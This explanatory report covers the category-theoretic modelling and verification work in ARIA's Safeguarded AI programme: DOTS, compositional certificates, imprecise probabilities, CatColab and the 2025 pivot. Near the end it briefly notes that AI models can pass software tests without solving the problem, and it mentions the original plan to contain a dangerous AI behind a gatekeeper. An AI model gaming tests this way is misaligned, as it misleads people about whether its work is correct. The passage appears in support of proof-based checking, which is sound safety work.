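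A double category has objects and, between them, tight arrows and loose arrows. Each kind composes with its own kind. There are also squares, which relate the two:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} A & \xrightarrow{\;\;w\;\;} & B \\ {\scriptstyle g}\big\downarrow & \varphi & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle k} \\ A' & \xrightarrow{\;\;w'\;\;} & B' \end{array}$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are loose arrows, $g$ and $k$ are tight arrows, and the square $\varphi$ records that they are compatible. Squares can be pasted horizontally and vertically. Pasting a two-by-two block gives the same result whether one starts with the rows or the columns.

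In DOTS, objects are interfaces, loose arrows are interactions, and tight arrows are maps between interfaces. In the heating example, $A$ is the interface of the room and controller side by side, $w$ is the lens that connects them, and $B$ is the interface of the joined machine. The bottom row contains the simple versions. The square is the correspondence between the two wirings.

The names "tight" and "loose" refer to how strictly the arrows compose. Three tight arrows in a row have exactly the same composite however they are grouped, while the composites of loose arrows need to agree only up to a consistent relabelling. Gluing diagrams requires the looser rule because the merged parts of three diagrams can get different names depending on which two are glued first.

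Libkind and Myers's formal definition is short. A module of systems is a symmetric monoidal loose right module over a symmetric monoidal double category. The word "module" comes from algebra, where numbers act on vectors by scaling them. In DOTS, interactions act on systems by turning them into other systems. They do so as loose arrows, which by convention come on the right. "Symmetric monoidal" means that one can put two systems side by side without connecting them, and that the order in which one does so makes no real difference. Written out, a module of systems consists of:

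- a symmetric monoidal double category of interfaces, interactions and the maps between them;
- a symmetric monoidal category whose objects are systems and whose arrows are maps of systems;
- a functor that gives the interface of each system, and the interface map that goes with each map of systems;
- an action, which takes a system $X$ with interface $A$ and an interaction $w$ from $A$ to $B$, and gives a system $X \cdot w$ with interface $B$.

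The action has to respect composition. If $v$ is a further interaction, starting from $B$, then

$$(X \cdot w) \cdot v \;\cong\; X \cdot (w \odot v),$$

where $\odot$ composes loose arrows and $\cong$ means "the same up to relabelling". So an engineer can wire a system in two stages or combine the wiring diagrams first and wire it once.

The action also applies to maps. Suppose $\alpha$ is a map from $X$ to $X'$, and $\varphi$ is a square from $w$ to $w'$ whose left edge is the interface map that goes with $\alpha$. Then there is a map

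$$\alpha \cdot \varphi : X \cdot w \to X' \cdot w'.$$

The table shows a special case of this. For the heated room, $\alpha$ simplifies the two machines side by side, $\varphi$ matches the wirings, and $\alpha \cdot \varphi$ is the parity map on the joined machine.

A more compact version of the theory adds a dummy object and treats each system as a loose arrow from that object to the system's interface. Maps of systems are then squares, and wiring a system means composing two loose arrows. The whole theory becomes one double category in which each item has a label such as "system" or "interaction". Mathematicians call this labelled double category a double barrel.

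### Open Petri nets

Petri nets fit the same definition, although they join by gluing and no signals pass between them. A Petri net has a set of species and a set of transitions, each of which uses up some individuals and produces others. An open Petri net also has a finite set of ports and a function that attaches each port to a species.

Libkind and Myers's example is an epidemic. One net contains the transition

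$$S + I \to I + I,$$

in which an infected person infects a susceptible one, and has ports at $S$ and $I$. Another contains recovery, $I \to R$, and has ports at $I$ and $R$. An interaction is a pair of functions between finite sets,

$$M \to J \leftarrow N,$$

which mathematicians call a cospan. The set $M$ contains the four ports of the parts, $J$ contains three junctions, and $N$ contains the ports of the result. Ports that go to the same junction get glued together. Sending both $I$ ports to one junction gives the usual SIR model, in which people are susceptible, then infected, then recovered.

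A map of open nets sends species to species, transitions to transitions and ports to ports, and it must preserve what each transition uses and produces. One such map, from the SIR model to the SIS model, merges "recovered" with "susceptible", so that people who recover can catch the disease again. In DOTS, we keep the infection and recovery nets as they are and map the wiring with three junctions to a wiring with two, where the $R$ port shares a junction with the $S$ port. The action then gives the map from SIR to SIS.

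Libkind and Myers treat this map as an abstraction that keeps the overall dynamics, but it preserves less than the parity map does. Every sequence of infections and recoveries in the SIR model has a counterpart in the SIS model, but the reverse isn't true. In the SIR model nobody catches the disease twice and the epidemic has to end, while in the SIS model it can go on indefinitely. How much we can learn from a valid map therefore depends on the kind of system, and a modeller has to check whether the map preserves the answer to the question at hand.

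### What DOTS adds to earlier frameworks

Researchers used double categories for open systems before DOTS. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis used them for structured cospans, a general method for gluing open diagrams, and included maps between systems with different interfaces. In that approach, much as in Baez and colleagues' open stock and flow diagrams, an open system is itself a loose arrow from an input interface to an output interface, so two systems join in series only if their interfaces match.

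This forces the person who draws a system to anticipate how others will use it. For example, to glue one species in a net to two different species in another net, the modeller has to give the first species two ports. In DOTS it has one port, and whoever connects the nets decides what to glue to it. This helps when one team models a battery and another team puts it into a grid years later. Patterson (2026), who works with Myers, similarly said in an online discussion that the split into a source and a target is artificial in many applications, and that modellers have to add extra structure to undo it. Patterson thought the operadic approach, especially the double operadic one, dealt with this well.

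Earlier operad-based theories kept the wiring separate from the systems, but they either left out maps between systems or allowed them only between systems with the same interface. The parity map changes the interface, so these theories would not allow it. Libkind and Myers present DOTS as combining the two lines of work, which seems accurate.

DOTS is a smaller step from Myers's own earlier work. That work, a 2021 paper and an unfinished book, already covered Moore machines, lenses, maps and trajectories, so most of the heating example could have appeared there. DOTS adds the side-by-side product and brings glued diagrams into the same framework. It also fixes a technical fault. According to Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026), in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, the examples in the 2021 paper treated interactions as if they composed exactly, when in general they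 do so only up to relabelling. DOTS treats interactions as loose arrows, which only need to compose up to relabelling.

Libkind and Myers also give recipes, which they call doctrines, for building whole modules of systems from a small amount of data. This may be the most useful novelty, because it spares people from proving the same rules again for each kind of model. One recipe covers machines with

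$$r: S \to O, \qquad u: I \times S \to F(S),$$

where the choice of $F$ determines the kind of uncertainty. If $F(S)$ is $S$ itself, the machine is deterministic. If it is the collection of subsets of $S$, the machine is nondeterministic, and if it is the collection of probability distributions on $S$, the machine is stochastic. These are the three kinds of dynamics that ARIA asked for. Other recipes cover differential equations, diagrams that people glue at ports, and systems that share variables, as in classical mechanics.

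The recipes also produce translations between kinds of model. Suppose the heater is unreliable, so that when it is on, the temperature rises with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. Dropping the probabilities leaves a nondeterministic model in which the temperature can either rise or fall. Dropping them before joining the room to its controller gives the same result as dropping them afterwards. Euler's method, which replaces a differential equation with a series of small steps, is another such translation.

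The 2025 paper gives no examples of two items on ARIA's list, hybrid systems (such as a grid that runs continuously but also switches between modes) and credal sets. Both were listed as open problems at the 2024 meeting.

### What modellers still have to supply

DOTS organises models that its users must supply. A real room loses heat faster on a cold night, and someone may open a window, so "up one degree or down one degree" describes it poorly. DOTS cannot reveal this, because every map in it compares one model with another. Comparing a model with the room requires measuring the room's temperature.

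DOTS gives the conditions that a simplification must meet, but people still have to find the maps. Somebody had to think of parity, and an important controller would need a better simplification.

Joining models of different kinds also remains difficult. Differential equations interact through lenses and Petri nets through cospans, so they belong to different modules, and a modeller must first translate them into a common one. In *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers outlined a way to do this, based on the work of the control theorist Jan Willems. The modeller translates each system into the set of ways it could behave over time, then joins those sets wherever the systems share a variable. For the heated room, this would mean keeping only the temperature and heater histories that fit together. Libkind and Myers left the details to later papers.

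The published examples are also still very small. At the start of the 2024 meeting, Owen Lynch asked the participants to ground any new theory in concrete examples. Lynch wrote in a retrospective that this is a good idea but very easy to forget "when you are a category theorist". The 2025 paper works through its examples carefully, but they are counters with a few states and epidemic models with a few boxes.

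### Extensions and the planned exposition

Although the theory is named for double operads, Libkind and Myers work with modules over double categories because these are easier to construct than algebras for double operads. They only conjecture how closely the two are related. Myers had wanted a good definition of a double operad for years, and Kevin Arlin worked one out more or less alone at the 2024 meeting.

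Libkind and Myers also postponed some proofs to a companion paper, including the proof that double barrels are equivalent to the more familiar definition of a module. *Comparing loose bimodules and double barrels using pseudo-models of enhanced sketches* (2025) compares the two definitions. Myers (2025) broadened the range of examples in *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets*, which describes a recipe for several varieties of Petri net.

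In July 2026, Lambert and colleagues developed another way to present the theory. It assigns to each interface the category of systems that have it, and to each interaction a functor that turns systems on one interface into systems on another, rather than putting everything into one labelled double category. Interactions are loose arrows, but functors are tight arrows in their double category, so the assignment has to exchange the two kinds and is therefore called "twisted". Lambert and colleagues show how to convert this presentation into double barrels and how to convert double barrels into it, and conjecture that each construction undoes the other.

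Researchers have also begun to attach logic to DOTS, so that a system can come with a specification or certificate. Nachmany did this for a fairly weak logic in a 2026 Topos seminar, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*. Nachmany's planned next steps included working out certificates for particular Moore machines, showing that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property, and writing up the procedure in full.

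In November 2025, Baez reported on Azimuth that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were due to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole framework by September 2026. After Dalrymple left the programme, the notes to his Cognitive Revolution interview, *Alignment with Awakening*, still gave September as the date for a thesis of several hundred pages on mathematical world modelling. It is unclear whether the thesis was finished by then. A published version was not easy to find in early December 2026, but the thesis may have appeared under another title or be circulating within the programme.

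## How guarantees for parts become guarantees for a whole

DOTS specifies how to join systems and compare models of them, but a gatekeeper needs a proof that the joined system meets its specification. Checking every joint state soon becomes impractical. Computer scientists have been able to avoid this since the 1980s with assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that each part's outputs meet a guarantee as long as its inputs meet an assumption, then checks that the guarantees and assumptions fit together.

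Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. The sender's messages collide with probability below 0.1. If that holds, the channel broadcasts a message with probability at least 0.8, and if the channel does that, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. Chaining these three statements proves, without building a joint model, that the whole system delivers a message with probability at least 0.7.

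### Assumptions and guarantees for machines

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, brought this style of proof into DOTS with funding from ARIA. For a Moore machine with update $u$ and readout $r$, they use a condition $\varphi$ that picks out the safe states, an assumption $\alpha$ about inputs and a guarantee $\gamma$ about outputs. The machine is certified if

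$$\varphi(s) \text{ and } \alpha(i) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(u(i,s)), \qquad \varphi(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(r(s)).$$

So a machine in a safe state stays safe if its input meets the assumption, and its output meets the guarantee.

For example, suppose a water tank loses half its water through a pipe every minute and gains at most 5 litres. If it starts with at most 10 litres, it will still hold at most 10 a minute later, and at most 5 will have flowed out. If the pipe leads to an identical tank, the first tank's guarantee about its outflow is the second tank's assumption about its inflow, so the same calculation covers a chain of any length.

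It even covers a ring in which the last tank empties into the first. Each tank's safety depends on the others, but only on their levels a minute earlier, so the reasoning isn't circular. If every tank starts with at most 10 litres, none ever holds more.

The wiring also needs a certificate, showing that the guarantees of the parts, together with the assumption about any outside input, imply the assumption of every part and the guarantee of the whole. Capucci and Myers prove that joining certified parts with certified wiring gives a certified whole. They also prove that a detailed model meets the corresponding specification if it has a valid map to a certified simple model.

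The joining rule can't prove that the heated room stays between 18 and 21 degrees once its temperature has settled. The room never goes above 21 because the heater is always off at that temperature. But the controller's guarantee has to allow the heater to be on or off, and the room's guarantee has to allow 21 degrees. Together they allow a room at 21 degrees with the heater on, which would reach 22. Raising the upper limit doesn't help, because a room at the new limit with the heater on would exceed that too. The room's safety depends on a relation between the states of the two machines, which separate guarantees can't express. Proving it would require treating the room and controller as one part and checking their joint states.

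### Two stable parts and an unstable whole

Engineers often want to know whether a system settles down after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere and always falling as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system settles, without anyone having to solve its equations.

Take two quantities that push each other up, with $a$ and $b$ positive:

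$$x' = -x + ay, \qquad y' = -y + bx.$$

If $y$ stays at zero, $x$ decays to zero, and $x^2$ is a Lyapunov function for it. The same goes for $y$ if $x$ stays at zero. When both are free to move, the solutions are combinations of $e^{\lambda t}$ for the two eigenvalues

$$\lambda = -1 \pm \sqrt{ab}.$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 and −1.5 | settles |
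| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.414 and −2.414 | grows, eventually doubling every 1.7 units of time |

The joined system settles only if $ab$ is below 1. At exactly 1, one eigenvalue is zero and a disturbance can persist forever.

Control theorists call this a small-gain condition. If $y$ stayed at size $r$, $x$ would settle at $ar$, which would push $y$ towards $abr$. The disturbance therefore shrinks as it goes round the loop if $ab$ is below 1. In general, each part's response is a function of the size of its input, and two systems meet the condition if applying one function and then the other to any positive size gives a smaller size.

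Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009), in *Small gain theorems for large scale systems*, review a recipe that turns Lyapunov functions for the two parts into one for the whole. In the example, one picks a number $c$ between $b$ and $1/a$, which is possible only if $ab$ is below 1, and uses

$$V = \max\left(|x|, \, |y|/c\right).$$

For $a = b = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, $V$ is the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$. The larger one shrinks at a rate of at least half its size, because the smaller one can cancel at most half of the larger one's decay. Dashkovskiy and colleagues extended the method to any number of systems, although proving that suitable scalings exist then requires a delicate topological argument.

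The condition can be too strict, because it depends only on the sizes of the effects. If $x' = -x + 2y$ and $y' = -y - 2x$, the product of the sizes is 4, but the system settles. The two effects cancel in the derivative of $x^2 + y^2$, so this sum falls at a rate of twice its own value. According to *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025), methods that account for such cancellation can work for networks of any size, while small-gain conditions don't in general.

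### The categorical rule for Lyapunov functions

Myers (2025), in *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, had announced the general approach in a talk. In the 2026 version for differential equations, assumptions and guarantees are numbers instead of true-or-false statements. Each part needs a smooth quantity $\varphi$ that is zero only at its resting state and satisfies

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} + \varphi \;\le\; \alpha(\text{input}) + \lambda(\varphi), \qquad \gamma(\text{output}) \le \varphi.$$

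The function $\lambda$, which Capucci and Myers call the slack, is an allowance for decay slower than the standard rate. Wiring two parts together uses up some slack $\kappa$ of its own:

$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \;\le\; \alpha_{\text{outside}} + \kappa(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2).$$

The guarantee for the whole must also be no larger than $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$. The sum $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ then satisfies the first inequality for the whole, with all the slacks added. Two more conditions are needed to conclude that the whole is stable. If $\Lambda$ is the total slack, $r - \Lambda(r)$ must start at zero and increase without limit as $r$ grows, and the outside assumption must depend only on the outside input. Then $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ is a Lyapunov function, so the system returns to rest after a small disturbance if nothing else pushes it, and small inputs move it only a small distance from rest.

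Capucci and Myers work through only the case where one system feeds another and gets nothing back, but their conditions also apply to the loop. Take $\varphi_1 = x^2$ and $\varphi_2 = cy^2$. Since $2axy$ is at most $x^2 + a^2y^2$,

$$\frac{d\varphi_1}{dt} + \varphi_1 = -x^2 + 2axy \le a^2y^2,$$

and in the same way $d\varphi_2/dt + \varphi_2 \le cb^2x^2$. Neither part needs any slack. If $c = a/b$, the two assumptions add up to

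$$a^2y^2 + cb^2x^2 = ab\,(x^2 + cy^2),$$

so the wiring uses slack $\kappa(r) = ab\,r$. This leaves $(1 - ab)\,r$, which increases only if $ab$ is below 1. The categorical rule has given the small-gain condition again.

This answer depends on the choice of $c$. For $a = 2$ and $b = 0.25$, the loop settles, since $ab$ is 0.5. But with $c = 1$ the check would fail, because the wiring would need a slack of $4r$. With $c = 8$, the wiring needs only $0.5r$. The rule doesn't specify which scaling to use, and the older theory gives more guidance on this.

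Adding the slacks can be wasteful too. The system $x' = -x/4$ settles, and with $\varphi = x^2$ it uses slack $r/2$. Two such systems side by side use a total slack of $r$, which leaves nothing, even though they aren't connected and both settle. Using $x^8$ instead of $x^2$ removes the need for slack in this example, but someone has to find that function.

The categorical version adds a common format in which assume-guarantee proofs about discrete machines, random processes and differential equations follow the same pattern, but it doesn't make the test for stability sharper. The wiring has its own certificate, which an engineer can reuse with any parts that have matching assumptions and guarantees, and a certified whole can become part of a larger system. Certificates also carry over along the maps in DOTS, including changes of variable. Control theorists already knew that certificates of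 input-to-state stability carry over under changes of variable, and that a chain of stable systems is stable.

Capucci and Myers have a general theorem that produces a theory of certified machines from a small amount of data, but it doesn't cover Lyapunov functions, partly because ordinary lenses have no place for slack. They had to construct that case directly. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) generalise Lyapunov's own theorem instead of the rules for joining systems. They list axioms under which a system is stable exactly when it has a categorical version of a Lyapunov function. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025) extends this result from flows to the systems that generate them.

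### Bounding harm when probabilities are uncertain

In Safeguarded AI, a specification usually limits the probability of harm, so proving that a system settles is not enough. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) named "imprecise reachability probabilities" as the most critical feature to model. A reachability probability is the chance that a system ever enters a given set of states, such as those in which there is a blackout. It is imprecise if the modeller knows only a range for it.

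Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, use a robot as an example. It needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose that it is crossing a road and that the danger is to be in the middle after two attempts. If the probabilities of success are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of this is

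$$p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)p_2.$$

The highest and lowest values occur when both probabilities are at the ends of their ranges, so only four combinations need checking. The worst is 0.6 and 0.6, which gives 0.48, so the robot meets a limit of 0.5. A quicker method would bound the two terms separately, at 0.36 each, and add them to get 0.72. This upper bound is valid but too high, because it uses a high $p_1$ in one term and a low $p_1$ in the other, and it would lead to rejecting an acceptable robot.

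Keeping track of which unknowns are the same also prevents the order of unrelated steps from affecting the result. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, showed that naming the unknown choices is enough. In their central example, a fair coin selects one of two branches, and each branch contains an unknown choice. One can add scores so that the unknown choice gives 0 or 10 in the first branch and 0 or −10 in the second. If both branches use the same unknown probability, the gains and losses cancel and the expected score is exactly 0. If the two probabilities can differ, the expected score can be anything from −5 to 5.

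Without names, one can rewrite the first program into the second using only rules that a compositional language ought to have, such as swapping independent steps and moving a step in or out of an "if" statement. Names block this rewriting because they record whether the two branches share an unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton proved that their method never gives looser bounds than the standard one based on sets of distributions. They also proved that adding any further equation between programs would either equate different sets of distributions or break compositionality. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) gives a complete set of rules for redrawing diagrams of such processes when all the quantities are binary.

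The 2026 paper turns the theory into a small programming language in which two pieces that use the same name cannot be combined until the programmer renames one of them. This is a sensible default for safety because treating two unknowns as one can hide the worst case, whereas the opposite mistake can only widen the range of possible results.

### Where composition fails

Evidence makes guarantees harder to combine, because the worst choice for each part may not be the worst for the whole. In *noDice*, Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) give an example that can be read as a question about harm. A fair coin sends a system down one of two routes, and a sensor then gives an all-clear. On the first route, the all-clear always appears and the chance of harm is 75%. On the second, an unknown choice selects option A or option B. Option A has a 50% chance of the all-clear and an independent 50% chance of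 harm. In option B, both chances are 5%.

A is clearly worse when the second route is considered alone, but given the all-clear, the overall chance of harm is about 67% with A and 72% with B. Under B the second route rarely produces an all-clear, so seeing one makes it more likely that the system took the dangerous first route. An analyst who found the worst case for each part separately would report 67%, which is too low. Gürtler and Kaminski therefore analyse the whole program together. In another example, a vehicle crosses a runway at unknown speeds while an unreliable sensor tracks it. They find that after three readings the chance that it is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%, a bound tight enough to be useful.

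Mertens and colleagues proved that assume-guarantee rules are sound for probabilities known only to lie within intervals, provided that the unknown values may change at every step in response to what has happened so far. The rules don't carry over directly if the values are unknown but fixed, which is often the more natural assumption about a component's failure rate. An engineer can still treat a fixed rate as one that might change, which is safe but can loosen the bound. The rules also fail when the parts are combined by multiplying their intervals, a common shortcut.

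The certificates an engineer has found may not meet a rule's conditions, even when the rule is sound. The method in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) constructs a certificate for each part from measurements and only then tests whether the certificates combine.

### How large a system researchers have certified

The categorical work that ARIA funded has so far dealt with very small systems. Capucci and Myers work through only one example of combining systems, which joins two of them, and they leave practical software to future work. They hope to extend the rules to supermartingale certificates, which bound probabilities over time, like the one for the battery.

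Liell-Cock and Staton tested their language on a family of problems with up to 13 unknown choices. Exact bounds for $k$ unknowns require $2^k$ calculations, which is 8,192 for 13 unknowns and about $10^{30}$ for 100, and theoretical results suggest that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general. Their software has two faster options. One uses interval arithmetic, which gives bounds that always contain the true answer but can be too wide, because it treats each use of a shared unknown as independent. On the example with the coin and the scores, it gives −5 to 5, although the answer is exactly 0. The other searches for the worst case by following gradients, and in their tests it was accurate only up to seven unknowns. This error is more worrying for safety, because missing the worst case makes a system look safer than it is.

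Researchers in Japan working outside ARIA's programme have reported much larger figures. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, studied Markov decision processes, in which a controller chooses actions with random results. Their software took 6 to 130 seconds to find the best expected reward in models with around 100 million states. For each component of a model, it calculates the expected reward and the chance of leaving by each exit. It needs both because what happens next depends on the exit. If the same component appears many times, the software analyses it once and reuses the result.

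The full description of a component can still be a problem because it may grow exponentially with the component's number of exits. In *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) considered the simpler question of whether a controller can return to a desired state again and again with probability 1, and found a polynomial-time method that avoids computing the full description.

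In both projects, control passes from one component to the next, so only one is active at a time, but the parts of a power grid all run at once. Watanabe and colleagues left this parallel composition out of their method and expected it to require far more information about each part.

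## From theory to software, and the narrowing of the programme

Few engineers will use this mathematics unless someone turns it into software. The most developed attempt is CatColab, a website where people build models together without writing code. The Topos Institute develops it with support from ARIA's programme and private grants.

Topos already had AlgebraicJulia, but most of its packages required users to learn the programming language Julia and some category theory. This kept the audience small and put off the people who might have built simpler apps on top. ModelCollab, the browser interface for epidemic models, was a rare exception. The Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) explains that the developers therefore decided to build category theory's first "killer app" themselves.

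### Building a model in CatColab

A CatColab user begins by choosing a "logic", meaning a language for one kind of model. The first release, in October 2024, had five. Two were for causal loop diagrams and stock and flow diagrams, which were familiar from the work on epidemics. The other three described genes that switch one another on and off, database layouts, and concepts and how they relate.

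The model is a notebook in which each cell declares one item, such as a variable or a link. A link must start and end at items of the right type that the user has already declared. CatColab can draw the model in a side panel, but users can't edit the model by dragging parts of the drawing. The developers thought graphical editors became unwieldy as models grew, and they would have had to build a new editor almost from scratch for each logic. Several people can work on the same notebook at once.

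Behind each logic is a double theory, a small double category that lists the kinds of item a model can contain and how they combine. For causal loop diagrams, it needs one object $V$, for variables, and two loose arrows, + and −, for links. The loose arrows compose by multiplying signs. A model $M$ assigns a set of variables to $V$ and, to each sign $s$, a set $M(s)$ of links that each have a source and a target. For any signs $s$ and $t$, it also has a function

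$$M(s) \times_{M(V)} M(t) \to M(st),$$

subject to the usual rules about identities and grouping. The left-hand side is the set of pairs in which the second link starts where the first one ends. Mathematicians call such a model a lax double functor. Users see none of this. They enter the direct links, and the software treats every path along them as a link too.

Because a path counts as a link, CatColab can find reinforcing loops of any length by searching for a single pattern, two variables with positive links in both directions. Causal loop diagrams and gene regulation share a theory, so the same code handles both and only the on-screen presentation differs. Stock and flow diagrams need a richer theory because some of their links run from a stock to a flow, which is itself an arrow.

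### Foxes, rabbits and grass

The example in the Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) uses two copies of a very small model in which prey feed predators (+) and predators eat prey (−). A user imports the model once with grass as the prey and rabbits as the predator, then again with rabbits as the prey and foxes as the predator. A shared variable for rabbits joins the two copies. The path from foxes to grass has two negative links, so its sign is positive, meaning that more foxes lead to fewer rabbits and therefore more grass.

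To simulate the model, someone has to supply numbers. CatColab can use the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting populations. With $G$, $R$ and $F$ for the amounts of grass, rabbits and foxes, and positive numbers for the other letters, these are

$$G' = G(r - aR), \qquad R' = R(-m + bG - cF), \qquad F' = F(-n + dR).$$

With one predator and one prey, equations of this type make both populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. One might expect the joined model to do something similar, but it hardly ever does. If $a = d = 1$, then

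$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(GF) = (r - R) + (R - n) = r - n.$$

If grass grows at a rate of 0.5 and foxes die at a rate of 0.3, the product of the two populations keeps doubling about every 3.5 units of time. If the rates are swapped, the product shrinks towards zero. A negative link from grass to itself, representing limited land, would allow all three populations to settle. CatColab joins the two copies correctly, but the modeller has to notice that this link is missing.

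By January 2026 CatColab also supported Petri nets, and Topos used one to reproduce a textbook model of how a bacterium breaks glucose down into lactate. Users could simulate a net with differential equations or as a random process. They could also check whether it could ever reach a given arrangement of tokens, a simple kind of verification.

The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) followed in June. It let users join stock and flow diagrams by sharing stocks, as StockFlow already did, so models in every CatColab logic could be joined at shared variables. Users could also write their own systems of polynomial differential equations and reuse them as parts of larger systems. A new connection to AlgebraicJulia should eventually allow more advanced simulations, such as models of individual agents, but in June it supported only a proof of concept.

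### Who uses it

Most of the visible interest in CatColab comes from people close to Topos. *ACT for Public Health* (Baez, 2025) introduced it to other category theorists that June. In July, Osgood, the disease modeller who had helped develop StockFlow, wrote about building models with CatColab on the Topos Institute's blog. Baez reported that in August Topos demonstrated it at a meeting in Bristol of about 50 category theorists and software engineers funded by ARIA.

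In January 2026 the Topos Institute judged that CatColab had only just reached the stage where its developers could have "serious conversations" with experts in other fields about what they needed. The developers had a workshop on modelling in global health coming up. None of this shows that an outside team relies on CatColab for its ordinary work, and the software may be too young for that. Topos was still looking for its first full-time CatColab engineer in July 2025, nearly ten months after the first release, according to the Topos Institute's *(Senior) Software Engineer [UK-25-SWE-1]* (2025). The Topos Institute's *Principal Research Engineer [UK-2026-PRE]* (2026) advertised a more senior post with a leading role in CatColab's development.

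### Why ARIA cancelled its machine learning award

ARIA had planned to pay a separate team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools. It had set aside £18 million for this, about 30% of the programme's budget and more than three times what it had planned to spend on theory. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection process and would put more into the tools instead.

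Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same thing. He now thought that many of the skills the workflow needed would soon appear in commercial models anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the teams. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", which Dalrymple hadn't realised was possible. The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards.

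The reasoning has held up well. By May 2026 ARIA could cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program on its own, which would take a human engineer two to seventeen weeks. An £18 million team would have had to compete with the large AI companies' next releases.

Dalrymple also hoped to extend the tools beyond the original plan, which covered controllers of physical systems such as power grids, to software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power stations and air traffic control used to rely on dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet, where AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. He planned to release the tools as open source so that AI companies could train models with them. A model can sometimes pass a set of software tests without solving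 the problem, but it is much harder to cheat a checker that requires a proof covering every case.

Rapid progress in AI also weakened the case for the original workflow, which kept a dangerous AI system contained and released only the products that passed the gatekeeper. ARIA had hoped to show companies a safer way to deploy such systems than an open chat service, but it later acknowledged that events had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. These included one run by HASH, a start-up that had interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains.

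### The second thesis

Ammann, the new director, had worked on the programme since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In the second thesis, published in May 2026, ARIA said that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow, the goal of the first thesis, had "become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder to attack.

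The thesis also renumbered the technical areas, so "TA2" means something quite different before and after May 2026.

| Original label | New label | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | TA1, Tooling | Theory, infrastructure, human–AI interaction and social questions |
| TA2, ML | None (cancelled) | Training AI to use the tools |
| TA3, Applications | TA2, Applications | Demonstrations, now starting with cybersecurity |

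By then ARIA had committed all the money for tooling but still had some left for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The planned infrastructure is a kind of database for models, specifications and proofs. Just as an ordinary database can reject an order from a customer who doesn't exist, this one could reject a theorem without a valid proof. It would store models as structured objects instead of text, which matters when many AI agents edit the same model. For example, one agent might add a power line to a grid while another deletes the substation at its end. Ordinary version control may accept both changes if they are in different parts of a text file. The new system should report that the line is missing an endpoint.

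Cybersecurity is a sensible place to begin because a DARPA programme called HACMS had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by hired testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who later became ARIA's chief executive, had led HACMS. The main obstacle was that proofs became very laborious as systems grew, and AI might help most with this problem. ARIA asked for one set of teams to build and verify critical components and another to attack them. It planned to close the call on 1 July 2026, but its *Funded projects* later listed rolling applications for the building track.

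For the category theorists, though, this is a rather indirect test. A firewall mostly applies fixed rules to discrete data, and existing proof tools suit that kind of problem fairly well. Verifying one doesn't require combining differential equations, random weather and unknown probabilities in a single model. The thesis includes those harder problems as later steps.

### What happened to the theory teams

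On 20 November 2025, about 60 people from the programme, many of them category theorists, were meeting in Edinburgh. Baez wrote on Azimuth that Dalrymple had changed the plan and cut all but a few teams off from the main project, leaving the others to "do whatever they want".

In Baez's account, the remaining work had three parts. Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build a "categorical core", software for writing programs directly in terms of categorical concepts. Myers would continue with DOTS. Others, including Master, would work on example applications. Master would build coloured Petri nets, in which tokens carry data.

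Baez had chosen not to join the programme. He said he hadn't talked to enough of the people involved, and apologised for any errors. The project pages fit his account only loosely. In summer 2026 ARIA still listed most of the theory projects as active, which is consistent with what he wrote if the teams kept their grants but no longer had to contribute to a common system. But ARIA also still described the group's intended output as a single definition of the languages, which sounds like the old plan.

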